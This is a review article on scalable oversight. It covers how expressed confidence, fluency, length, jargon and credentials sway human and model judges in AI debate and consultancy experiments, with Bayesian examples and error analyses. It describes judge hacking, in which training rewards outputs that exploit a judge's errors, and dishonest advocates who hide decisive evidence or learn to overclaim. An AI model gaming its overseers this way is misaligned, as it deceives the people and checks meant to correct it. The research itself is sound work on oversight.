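# How confidence, fluency and authoritative style mislead the judges who oversee AI

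## What oversight judges do and which cues can mislead them

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot easily check. Several proposed solutions rely on a judge, either a person or an AI model weaker than the one being supervised. The judge reads arguments about an answer and decides whether the answer is correct. The judge often cannot work out the answer independently and has to rely on the arguments, so a wrong answer may win because its advocate sounds certain, writes smoothly, argues at length or cites authorities.

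*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the simple example of a model writing code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. They could at least test the code by running it, but research is harder to check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which is about handing AI safety research over to AI agents, warns that the agents' solutions may involve arguments humans cannot evaluate, and that the mistakes left after training will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Human judgement also matters beyond the final check. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, traces it through every stage of training, from curating data to overseeing the finished system.

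A judge's verdict can serve as a decision, as when a reviewer approves code that an engineer then uses, or as a training reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, developers train a second model to predict those preferences, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model so that its outputs score higher. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model makes the comparisons instead. A mistaken reward does more than the one-time damage of a mistaken decision, because training makes whatever earned the reward more frequent. Judge hacking occurs when this process raises approval through the judge's errors without improving the answers.

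### Debate and consultancy on one question

Suppose the question is why the captain in a short story turns the ship back to port. The correct answer is that the water tanks are leaking. The wrong answer is that the crew is about to mutiny. The judge has not read the story and the advocates have. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran debates of this form over science-fiction stories, with people in every role. Under their rules the ship debate would go like this:

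1. The judge reads the question and both answers and writes down a probability for each, about 50% here.
2. Two debaters, one for each answer, write opening statements without seeing each other's. Each has 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be quotations that the software certifies as verbatim. The debater for the leak quotes a line about a falling gauge. The debater for the mutiny quotes a line in which the sailors will not meet the captain's eye.
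3. The judge revises the probabilities and responds, perhaps by asking whether any sailor makes a threat.
4. The debaters reply in turn and may attack each other's case. The debater for the leak might quote the following sentence, in which the sailors turn out to be ashamed of having hidden the damage.
5. The judge accepts a small penalty and asks for another round, or ends the debate. The last probabilities are the verdict.

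In a consultancy on the same question, a single advocate, the consultant, is randomly assigned an answer to defend. If that answer is the mutiny, the judge still sees both answers and can still ask about threats, but the consultant quotes the averted eyes, answers the question with another ominous line, and never mentions the gauge. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's character limits so that each round held as much text as a round of debate. They meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which people who cannot tell true outputs from false ones end up training a model merely to sound truthful. Ordinary RLHF is milder because the model isn't assigned a wrong answer to defend half the time.

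When the judge is a model, a program places the question, the two answers and the transcript in the model's prompt, and the model outputs a choice. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran both debates and consultancies this way. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and the researchers showed every debate in both speaking orders. In the consultancies, the judge model questioned the consultant before choosing.

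*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on mathematics problems that turned such choices into a reward. A model wrote a solution, the same model in a second role wrote a critique, and a weaker judge model read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share, so six votes out of eight gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The debate rewards did not use the answer key, which the researchers kept for measuring the effects of training. If the ship debaters were models trained this way, training would favour whichever speeches for the mutiny drew the most votes, for whatever reason they drew them.

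### A missing text and a missing skill

The judge of the ship question lacks information that an hour with the story would provide. Researchers like this arrangement because it creates an expert and a non-expert out of equally able people. In the debates of Michael and colleagues, the quotations in one round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal remark in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate experiments often use judges who lack decisive evidence. They asked instead whether a critic helps a weaker judge check an answer.

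Kenton and colleagues showed the judge model the whole problem and the whole written solution, but not the solver's private working. The judge was worse at mathematics than the solver. It got 66.7% of the validation problems right by itself, while the solver reached about 75% at its best under debate training. Carro and colleagues withheld no text from their judges, who were laypeople and mostly weaker models assessing claims about unfamiliar science and technology. A layperson who has never heard of the topic lacks facts as well as skill, so it is harder to separate the two in that study.

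A judge who cannot read the story can still rely on the certified quotations, which an advocate can select misleadingly but cannot invent. A judge who can see all the material could in principle check each step, but plausibly relies on how the argument is presented when checking gets too hard. A result about style from one of these settings may well not apply to the other.

### The style cues

A style cue is a feature of an argument's presentation that a judge may take as a sign of correctness. All the examples below defend the mutiny without adding evidence for it.

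| Cue | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed confidence | How certain the advocate sounds | "There is no doubt whatever that the crew was about to mutiny." |
| Fluency | How smoothly the argument reads | "The silence, the lowered eyes, the turning wheel: everything on that deck speaks of mutiny." |
| Length | How much text the advocate supplies | The advocate makes the point about the lowered eyes and then makes it again for three more paragraphs. |
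| Jargon | Technical or professional vocabulary | "The crew displays textbook pre-mutinous affective withdrawal." |
| Citations and credentials | Sources or titles that the advocate offers as backing | "As a naval historian I know a mutiny when I see one, and the standard scholarship agrees." |
| Formatting | Headings, bullet points, bold type | The advocate sets out the same two sentences as bullet points under a bold heading. |

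*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) defines biases named after two of these cues. Verbosity bias is the tendency to favour longer responses whether or not the extra content improves them. Pro-jargon bias is the tendency to mistake specialised language that adds no information for rigour or expertise. Authority bias is a similar tendency to trust citations, credentials and expert labels regardless of the evidence behind them.

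These cues can still be useful. UK AISI's agenda notes that non-experts can judge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness. A cue's validity is how well it separates correct from incorrect arguments in a given setting. If half the arguments in a collection are correct, and 70% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones sound certain, then an argument that sounds certain is correct 64% of the time (0.35 out of 0.55). A judge with no other evidence is right to use that cue. Once every advocate has learned to sound certain, the figure drops to 50% and the cue carries no information. Trusting every argument less would not help the judge much, because the judge needs discrimination, the ability to tell good arguments from bad.

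Expressed confidence is also easy to mix up with the judge's confidence, which is how sure the judge is of the verdict. In the ship consultancy, the consultant's "no doubt whatever" is expressed confidence, and the 80% that the judge then writes beside "mutiny" is the judge's confidence. The two can differ. A blustering advocate may leave a judge at 50%, while a hesitant one with a good quotation may bring the same judge to 95%.

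### What the 2018 proposal assumed about judges

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way of training AI. In its running example, two agents debate where to go on holiday, one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The human judge can follow the exchange without having known any of this beforehand. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, honesty wins debates, so training agents to win makes them honest. After training, the agents can simply give their answers without debating.

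Debate works only if judges can recognise a refutation when they see one. Irving and colleagues assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in it, so they expected that a model less capable than the debaters could learn to predict human verdicts and replace human judges. Their mathematical argument represents the judge as an algorithm H that outputs true or false and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows moderately with the size of the question. Unaided, H can settle questions in the class P. If one agent supplies a piece of evidence x, H can settle questions in NP, whose answers may be hard to find but are easy to check. If a second agent then replies with y, the first agent wins on question q when there is some x for which H(q, x, y) = 1 for every possible y. With enough turns, the method reaches PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can settle with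 a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. However, the theorem lets the mathematician choose an H that suits the question, while people training a model have to use whatever judge is available.

Their one completed experiment left out style, because the debaters argued with pixels instead of words. Two programs argued about a handwritten digit by revealing its pixels, one at a time, to an image classifier. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when it saw six that the debaters had picked.

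They were much less sure about people. They worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. They also imagined a debater who makes one emotionally convincing point and one weak one. The opponent shows that the weak point is misleading, which should decide the debate, but the judge still believes the convincing one. They supposed that debate works if judges perform above some threshold, and called it "an empirical question" whether humans are good enough.

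Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that debate acts as an amplifier, so its effect depends on the judge. A judge who corrects biases when someone points them out may reach better answers than anyone could alone. If the judge welcomes arguments that flatter a bias, a debater's best strategy is to supply them, and the outcome is worse than with no debate. Theory cannot show which kind of judge people are, and Irving and Askell admitted that the threshold itself was only an intuition. They proposed experiments with people in all the roles, because language models of the time could not hold a real debate. The experiments would use questions where the experimenters know the truth, the judge does not, and the false answer is plausible.

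Their own informal trials were not reassuring. In a debate on theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question, the honest debater never noticed, and the judge picked the liar. A win for the honest debater over a random liar would not prove much either, since a more practised liar might do better. They wanted experiments to test, among other things, whether researchers can identify good judges, whether training helps, and whether calm, factual debates are easier to judge than emotional ones.

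According to *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, both UK AISI's outline of a safety case for debate and Anthropic's research agenda still treat systematic human error as a weak point of debate. There is also some evidence for the threshold, at least for model judges. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, summarises tests on code and logic in which debate beat the simpler methods when the weak judge was above a certain level of capability.

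### Accuracy, calibration and the pull of a cue

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. The judges in the study by Michael and colleagues reached 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy.

Calibration is the match between a judge's confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated judge gives verdicts at 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. To get honest probabilities, Michael and colleagues scored each judge by log₂ p, where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, and subtracted 0.05 for each extra round. Under this rule, overstating confidence lowers a judge's expected score. A judge who believes an answer at 70% expects to score −0.88 by reporting 70% and −2.00 by reporting 99%. These judges were fairly well calibrated on debates, but overconfident when they were very sure. Carro and colleagues used a scale from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100.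 These ratings are not probabilities, because a judge with no confidence in a choice between two answers still has an even chance of being right. They can rank verdicts by confidence but can't directly test calibration. They still showed an effect that accuracy alone would have missed, which is that consultancy made people more confident while leaving their accuracy about the same (51% before, 49% after).

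The pull of a cue is how far it moves verdicts towards the side that uses it, whichever side that is. Liu and colleagues measured pull with 369 people, who each judged one debate about a detective mystery. In most of the debates, one side's speeches had been rewritten to use a persuasive device. Sometimes that side was accusing the culprit, and sometimes an innocent suspect. Pull was half the difference between how often judges chose a side when it had the device and how often they chose it when its opponent did. It came to 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). That figure pools results for jargon, length, anchoring on early information and logical fallacies, and the last two go beyond style. Tests of model judges can be more mechanical. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tests for verbosity bias with a fixed string of innocuous padding, which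 adds only length.

A judge's average accuracy can completely hide the pull of a cue. Suppose a judge gets 60% of debates right when no cue is present, and a cue pulls the judge by 10 points toward whichever side has it. The judge then scores 70% when the correct side has the cue and 50% when the wrong side does. A study that splits the cue evenly between the sides reports 60%, as if the cue had no effect. In the study by Liu and colleagues, judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which averages out close to chance. (Each story kept one speaking order throughout, so some of that gap may come from the stories.) In recorded debates, nobody has balanced the cue between the sides. If the cue is good writing and the honest advocates happen to be the better writers, the judge in the example scores 70%, but would score 50% if the liars learned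 to write that well and the honest side wrote plainly.

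## Theory and psychology: why people trust speakers who sound sure and expert

Psychologists studied most of these cues decades before anyone proposed AI debate. Their experiments involve stock tips, courtroom witnesses and photographs of strangers, so they don't directly show how a judge will behave in an AI debate. But they help explain why the cues persuade people and when it is sensible to trust them.

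### The confidence heuristic

Thomas and McFadyen proposed the confidence heuristic in 1995 using game theory, without an experiment. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, illustrate it with two friends, Ava and Ben, choosing a restaurant. Ava's sister has eaten at both places, and Ben knows nothing about either. If Ava sounds surer, it makes sense for Ben to go along with her, even without hearing her reason.

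The model assumes that speakers sound about as certain as their information warrants, and that listeners give more weight to speakers who sound more certain. Thomas and McFadyen proved that this leads a pair to the best joint choice when both people want the same outcome, and that shared interest is essential. Pulford and colleagues contrast Ava with a used-car dealer who promises a car is good for another five years. The dealer knows more than the customer, but the customer has good reason to ignore the dealer's confident tone. A debater or consultant is in the dealer's position, since both succeed by being believed.

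Pulford and colleagues then tested the model on people who did have a common interest. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to pick a suspect from nine photographs. One student had a computer-made likeness that closely resembled the suspect, and the other had one that didn't strongly resemble anyone. They could talk but not show each other the images. Each earned 40p if both picked the right face, 20p if both picked the same wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed. The student with the good likeness prevailed on 61% of trials and the student with the poor one on 32%. When 82 other students compared the sizes of geometric shapes, the figures were 86% and 8%. In a third experiment, the effect was similar whether pairs spoke face to face or typed messages, which is relevant to debates held in writing.

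These experiments varied the evidence, not the tone. A student with a good likeness could also describe the ears and the hair, so sounding sure may not account for all of the persuasion. The effect was larger with shapes, which left less to describe, but that task was also easier. Students with strong evidence also tended to suggest an answer first, which may have persuaded their partners. Michael and colleagues removed that signal by having debaters write their opening statements simultaneously.

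Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman (2025), in *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, removed the partners' shared interest in both being right. They had 55 pairs of students compare shapes for a chance to win money. Two right answers were worth £30 each, but a student who was right while the partner was wrong could win £60. Students with strong evidence held back the right answer at first on 31% of trials, and on others they suggested the wrong one. Their partners still chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so advice was useful even from someone with a motive to deceive. However, these students could do reasonably well by being honest, and many were, whereas a consultant assigned the wrong answer has to mislead the judge every time.

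Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, used the name "confidence heuristic" more broadly, for people's assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated. The other agreed with the first on the direction of every stock but gave estimates about 15 points more extreme, such as 80% instead of 65%. Both were therefore right about the direction of 18 of the 24 stocks. According to Wake Forest University's press release about the research, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser.

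*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) points out that some of the students may have misread the track record instead of being swayed by the confident tone. When a stock rises, an adviser who said 80% was closer than one who said 65%. A student who looks at the stocks one at a time sees the extreme adviser do better on 18 of them, and has to consider the whole series to notice the overconfidence. The students also seem to have had no money at stake in the choice.

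It isn't clear who is most susceptible. Price and Stone found some sign that students who enjoy thinking preferred the extreme adviser more strongly. But *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation seemed very certain. The findings may differ because enjoying thinking is not the same as questioning a first impression.

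A well-known exception to people's tendency to trust confident speakers did not replicate. Karmarkar and Tormala reported in 2010 that experts recommending a restaurant were more persuasive when they expressed uncertainty. Other researchers repeated the experiment with 1,018 people and found that experts were more persuasive when they sounded certain, by 0.28 standard deviations. For non-experts, the difference was 0.10 and not statistically significant.

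### Fluency, length and expert manner

Processing fluency is the ease with which someone reads or understands a statement. *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) tested whether it affects belief. In the study, 229 undergraduates saw 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true at about the rate expected by chance, and the easier-to-read ones true significantly more often.

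The effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement has a larger effect, which Dechêne and colleagues put at 0.49 in a 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies. Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement easier to process is likely to make it seem truer. If so, polished prose should have the same effect, but they varied only legibility, and a well-written argument differs from a clumsy one in more than ease of reading.

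One explanation is that people have learned to associate fluency with truth because the two usually go together. *Reversing the Truth Effect* tests this by changing the association. After a learning phase in which fluent statements tended to be false, people judged fluent statements to be less true. What they learned from statements made fluent by colour also carried over to statements made fluent by repetition. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found the association harder to reverse when they trained people with repetition than with colour. So the effect of fluency can change, but people need to find out which statements were true, and a judge overseeing a stronger model often never does.

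Length persuades people for a different reason. According to *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010), most theories of persuasion predict that a speaker's credibility matters more when people have little ability or motivation to think about the message. Petty and Cacioppo applied this idea to the number of arguments in a 1984 experiment, giving students either three or nine arguments, strong or weak, for compulsory final-year exams. Students whom the exams would not affect agreed more when given nine arguments, even weak ones. Students who expected to sit the exams agreed more when given extra strong arguments, but less when given extra weak ones. People paid to judge a stronger model are presumably motivated to weigh its arguments, but may not be able to. On this theory, a judge who can't follow the arguments will go by how many there are, however hard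 they try.

The best-known study of expert manner is *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), by Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly. They hired an actor to pose as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and lecture on game theory in the education of physicians. The lecture was charming but full of contradictions, invented words and non sequiturs. Fifty-five educators and mental-health professionals, some of whom watched it on video, mostly rated it favourably.

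This is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Naftulin and colleagues had no comparison lecture with real content, or with the same content and a dull speaker, so they could not separate the effects of charm and credentials. Listeners can also enjoy a lecture without believing it. Peer and Babad repeated the study in 2014 with the original video and got similar ratings, but when asked directly, the students did not think they had learned much.

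In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, with or without logically irrelevant remarks about the brain. Laypeople and students in a neuroscience course found the explanations more satisfying with the remarks, especially when the explanations were bad. Neuroscience experts did not. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025), Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon could make an explanation more satisfying even while making it harder to understand, because readers assumed that the unfamiliar terms filled gaps in it.

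But difficult language can also count against a writer. Oppenheimer reported in 2006 that readers judged authors who used needlessly long words as less intelligent. Jargon may make a writer sound expert and still make the argument less fluent, so its effect probably depends on the reader and on whether the terms seem necessary. Liu and colleagues later tested jargon and length in AI-written debates.

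### When following a cue is reasonable

Bayes' rule determines how far a cue should move a judge. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after hearing the cue = odds before × (chance of the cue if the argument is correct ÷ chance of the cue if it is wrong)

The advocates in the earlier example sound certain 70% of the time when correct and 40% when wrong. The ratio for sounding certain is 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, which raises the judge's probability that an advocate is correct from 50% to 64%, as before. The ratio for sounding hesitant is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, which lowers that probability from 50% to 33%.

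If all advocates learn to sound certain 95% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, the likelihood ratio becomes 1 and the judge should stay at 50%. A judge who still weighs tone as before will move to 64% when an advocate sounds certain, which is 14 percentage points too high.

Relying on tone does little damage to accuracy if the judge knows nothing else, because the verdict would have been a guess anyway. It matters more when the judge has some real evidence. A judge who has noticed a gap in the argument might, leaving tone aside, give it a 40% chance of being correct, or odds of 2 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 1.75 to account for tone gives 3.5 to 3, or 54%, so the judge now accepts an argument they would have rejected on the evidence alone.

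In a debate, exactly one of the two advocates is correct, and the judge hears both. Assume that each advocate's tone depends only on whether that advocate is correct. If both sound certain, the ratios cancel, and even a judge using the old weights stays at 50%. If only one sounds certain, the old weights give odds of 3.5 to 1 (1.75 divided by 0.5) in that advocate's favor, so the judge sees a 78% chance that the advocate is correct. The table shows how often each case occurs once everyone sounds certain 95% of the time.

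| What the judge hears | How often | Estimate with the old weights | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The consultant sounds certain | 95% | 64% | 50% |
| The consultant sounds hesitant | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| Both debaters sound equally certain or hesitant | 90.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Only one debater sounds certain | 9.5% | 78% for that debater | 50% |

The judge in a consultancy gets the probability wrong every time, because no second advocate offsets the effect of the first one's tone. Errors in debate are twice as large but occur in fewer than one debate in ten. The judge who had noticed a gap would also stay at 40% if both debaters sounded certain.

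However, the cue cancels out only if both sides use it equally. Suppose honest debaters keep hedging and sound certain 70% of the time, while dishonest ones sound certain 95% of the time. The dishonest debater is then the only one who sounds certain in 28.5% of debates, and the honest debater is the only one in 3.5%. When just one side sounds certain, that side is correct about 11% of the time, but a judge using the old weights still gives it a 78% chance of being correct. A judge who goes by tone alone, and guesses when the debaters sound alike, reaches the correct verdict 37.5% of the time. Consultancy with the same advocates would give the same rate, so debate offers no protection here. Training the honest debaters to win would presumably make them sound certain too, which would restore the balance but also teach them to overclaim.

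Eyewitnesses' confidence can be informative when the police test their memory properly, but Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how an investigation can make it unreliable. An officer shows a witness a line-up of only suspects. The witness hesitantly picks one, and the officer says the choice was clearly right. The witness sounds more confident the next time, and by the trial the jury hears an honest witness identify the wrong person with high confidence. The officer's approval made the witness more confident but no more accurate, and a training reward for sounding sure could do the same to a model.

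### When a confident adviser turns out to be wrong

A debater can also reply to a confident opponent by showing that the opponent has made a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) studied how an error affects a witness's credibility. According to *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007), 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain, and in half the versions also got a time wrong by an hour and a half. Students found the sure witness more credible than the uncertain one when the witness made no error, but less credible when the witness made one.

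In a second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, the participants found the unconfident one more credible.

An error on a side issue was therefore enough to reverse people's preference. In a debate, this could help an honest debater facing a confident liar, but it could equally help a liar who catches a confident, honest opponent in an irrelevant mistake.

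MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, argue that people take confidence as a valid sign that a speaker is right until they learn something about how well that speaker's confidence tracks accuracy. In two further experiments with opposing witnesses, neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. Trust also depends on whether the speaker had good grounds. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, give the example of a witness who confidently identifies the wrong person because the suspect has an identical twin. In their experiments, strong evidence restored trust in a confident speaker who had turned out to be wrong, and weak evidence damaged trust in one who had turned out to be right.

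Vullioud, Clément and colleagues suggest in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* that a confident speaker accepts a larger penalty if the message proves unreliable, which gives listeners a reason to believe it. This works among people who will deal with each other again. A debater whom the judge meets only once has no reputation to lose, so the penalty has to come from losing the debate, and the opponent has to expose the error before the verdict.

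Sah and colleagues measured how much influence and credibility an adviser kept. In their first experiment, 184 people estimated the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. After each estimate, they received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body, and they could then revise their answer. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and either about 95% or about 30% confident, and participants learned the true weight each time. For the last five, they received advice with no confidence figure and got no feedback.

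On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated an inaccurate adviser's credibility at 2.23 if the adviser had been confident and 2.84 if unsure. Confidence slightly raised the ratings of accurate advisers (4.00 against 3.67). Overconfidence therefore backfired in the ratings, but an adviser's earlier confidence made no significant difference to influence. Sah and colleagues measured influence as how far people moved from their first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. It was 0.84 for accurate advisers and 0.54 for inaccurate ones, so people who had watched an adviser fail five times in a row still moved about halfway towards the next piece of advice.

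A second experiment, with 377 people and five photographs, varied whether participants could find out that the adviser was wrong. Some got free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, some got none, and others could buy feedback before each photograph for one lottery ticket. An excellent estimate earned at most two tickets.

| Feedback on the adviser | Influence of confident advisers | Influence of unsure advisers | Statistically significant difference? |
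|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | No |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | Yes |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | Yes |

Without feedback, people moved almost all the way towards a confident adviser's position, whether or not the adviser was right. They were much more guarded when rating credibility, giving confident advisers 3.54 and unsure ones 3.20. Asking judges how far they trust an advocate may therefore understate how far the advocate moves their verdicts.

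Perhaps the most worrying result for oversight is that, when feedback was for sale, people checked confident advice less. Out of five opportunities, they bought feedback 0.63 times on average when the adviser was confident and 1.58 times when the adviser was unsure. Among those who never bought any, confident advisers had about twice the influence of unsure ones (0.83 against 0.42). Among buyers there was no difference, but they chose to buy, so they may have been more careful people to begin with.

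The judges in the debates of Michael and colleagues also faced a small penalty for each extra round of scrutiny. If a confident opening makes a judge less willing to accept that penalty, the debate may end before the opponent gets to the error. This is a guess, because the advisers in the adviser experiments had no opponent, and an opponent's objections might prompt the checks that people otherwise skip.

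The witness and weight experiments also presented the error as a fact, whereas a judge in a debate hears about it from an interested party and must first work out whether it is an error at all. That takes attention, and so does keeping track of how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that adults discredited poorly calibrated informants while children of five and six did not, and that adults became worse at using calibration when they had to do a second task at the same time. A judge struggling to follow a technical argument may have the same trouble, even after the opponent has correctly pointed out the mistake.

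## Debate and consultancy experiments that record how judges go wrong

In most experiments on AI debate, researchers give each advocate an answer to defend, let the advocates write their own arguments, and count how often the judge picks the right answer. Some researchers have also read through the wrong verdicts to work out why the judge erred. None of the main experiments below varied style by itself, which Liu and colleagues did with their rewritten speeches.

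### Early experiments on short stories

The first results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave 16 judges questions about short stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. The judges saw quotations supporting each answer and, for some questions, also an argument for each side and a round of rebuttals. They could look at the story too, but had only five minutes per judgement. With the arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time, wrong 20.7%, and abstained on the rest. With only the quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The difference was not statistically significant, and an earlier experiment with one round of arguments had found no benefit either.

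The arguments may have affected how sure the judges were. When there was little reward for abstaining, judges who read arguments were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right. The extra confident errors disappeared once the researchers changed the bonuses so that abstaining was the better choice for judges who were less than 75% sure. In a survey after the pilot, several judges said they had chosen the answer with the more detailed case. A more detailed case may contain more evidence or may only be longer, and the survey doesn't show which was true here.

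Michael and colleagues suspected that judges who can skim the story pay little attention to the arguments. Their judges never saw the story, and reached 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judges 40% of the time.

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, as the advocate. Judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, which was not a significant difference. They were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. GPT-4 presumably wrote as smoothly as the students did, so fluency alone was not enough to make a wrong answer convincing. It quoted much less of the story than the human consultants did, and often repeated quotations.

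The human judges varied in skill. The top two judged 36 human debates between them and got every one right, and everyone in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. A judge with the average accuracy of 84% would get 36 in a row right about once in 500 attempts. But the researchers identified the top two after seeing the results, so luck may explain some of their record.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar stories but had language models do all the arguing. Over three rounds, debaters could use up to 150 words per argument and consultants up to 300, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The 21 human judges reached 88% accuracy in debate, 78% in consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question. Model judges did worse, at 76%, 54% and 48%. Human judges who could question the debaters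 were no more accurate than those who read a finished transcript.

All of these later judges lacked a text that the advocates had. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, also tested model judges on tasks with no hidden text. According to Carro and colleagues, debate on these tasks was not consistently better than having the judge answer directly, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Debate still did better than consultancy. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suggested that judging a debate may be unfamiliar to models tuned to answer questions directly.

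### Causes of the wrong verdicts

Khan and colleagues collected 953 human verdicts in their final test, and 161 were wrong. For each wrong verdict, they read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story. Judges erred in 22% of consultancies (about 100) and 12% of debates (about 60). The table below leaves out some rarer causes, and its columns add up to more than 100% because a wrong verdict could have more than one cause.

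| Cause of the error | Wrong verdicts in consultancy | Wrong verdicts in debate |
|---|---|---|
| The judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer | 74% | – |
| The judge went along with a wrong consultant who had no plausible evidence | 14% | – |
| The judge misread the exchange or missed key evidence in it | 11% | 25% |
| The advocate for the right answer chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
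| The advocate for the right answer did not respond adequately to the opponent | – | 26% |
| Quotations could not easily show that the right answer was right | 5% | 26% |
| The judge relied on a mistaken intuition | 3% | 5% |

The most common problem in consultancy was evidence that the judge never saw. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer quoted passages that seemed to support it and avoided the ones that would have shown it was wrong. Judges asked for contrary evidence and often didn't get it. They then couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding evidence or was honest and had none to show.

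Most of the errors in debate happened because the debater defending the right answer argued poorly. The story often contained a sentence that would have settled the question, but the debater didn't quote it or repeated an old quotation instead. Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern with human advocates. Judges failed to extract key evidence in 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, and honest debaters neglected important evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong.

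It is hard to say how much of this to blame on style. Khan and colleagues' list has no entry for it. The nearest is the 14% of consultancy errors in which the judge believed a consultant who had no plausible evidence, so something else must have persuaded the judge. Michael and colleagues did list style, and attributed 8% of the wrong verdicts in each format to rhetoric and style. They attributed a further 13% of the debate errors and 8% of the consultancy errors to judges deciding on the basis of superficial behaviour. Each format had only about 25 wrong verdicts, so each of these percentages represents two or three sessions. Even if the two categories never overlapped, style would account for about a fifth of the errors in debate and a sixth of those in consultancy.

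These figures may well be too low, because it is easier to see from a transcript what would have prevented an error than what persuaded the judge. Suppose the consultant in the ship example quotes the averted eyes, never mentions the falling gauge, and convinces the judge. The researchers would attribute the error to the omission of the gauge. But a judge who knew that half of all consultants defend the wrong answer could have stayed at 50%. The judge may have gone to 80% because the averted eyes looked like good evidence, or because the consultant sounded certain. Similarly, if the honest side in a debate chooses its quotes badly and the other side writes well, the researchers would attribute the error to the quotes, even though the writing may have persuaded the judge.

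The judges did not think style had swayed them. Of the 16 who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. But the adviser experiments of Sah and colleagues suggest that people do not always notice what persuades them.

A side experiment by Khan and colleagues comes closer to separating prose from evidence. They gave a model judge only the advocates' quotations, only their arguments, or both. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate with the quotations alone and least accurate with the arguments alone. Adding the arguments to the quotations therefore made the judge less accurate. But the arguments contained interpretations and possibly false claims as well as style, so this still doesn't show that style caused the drop.

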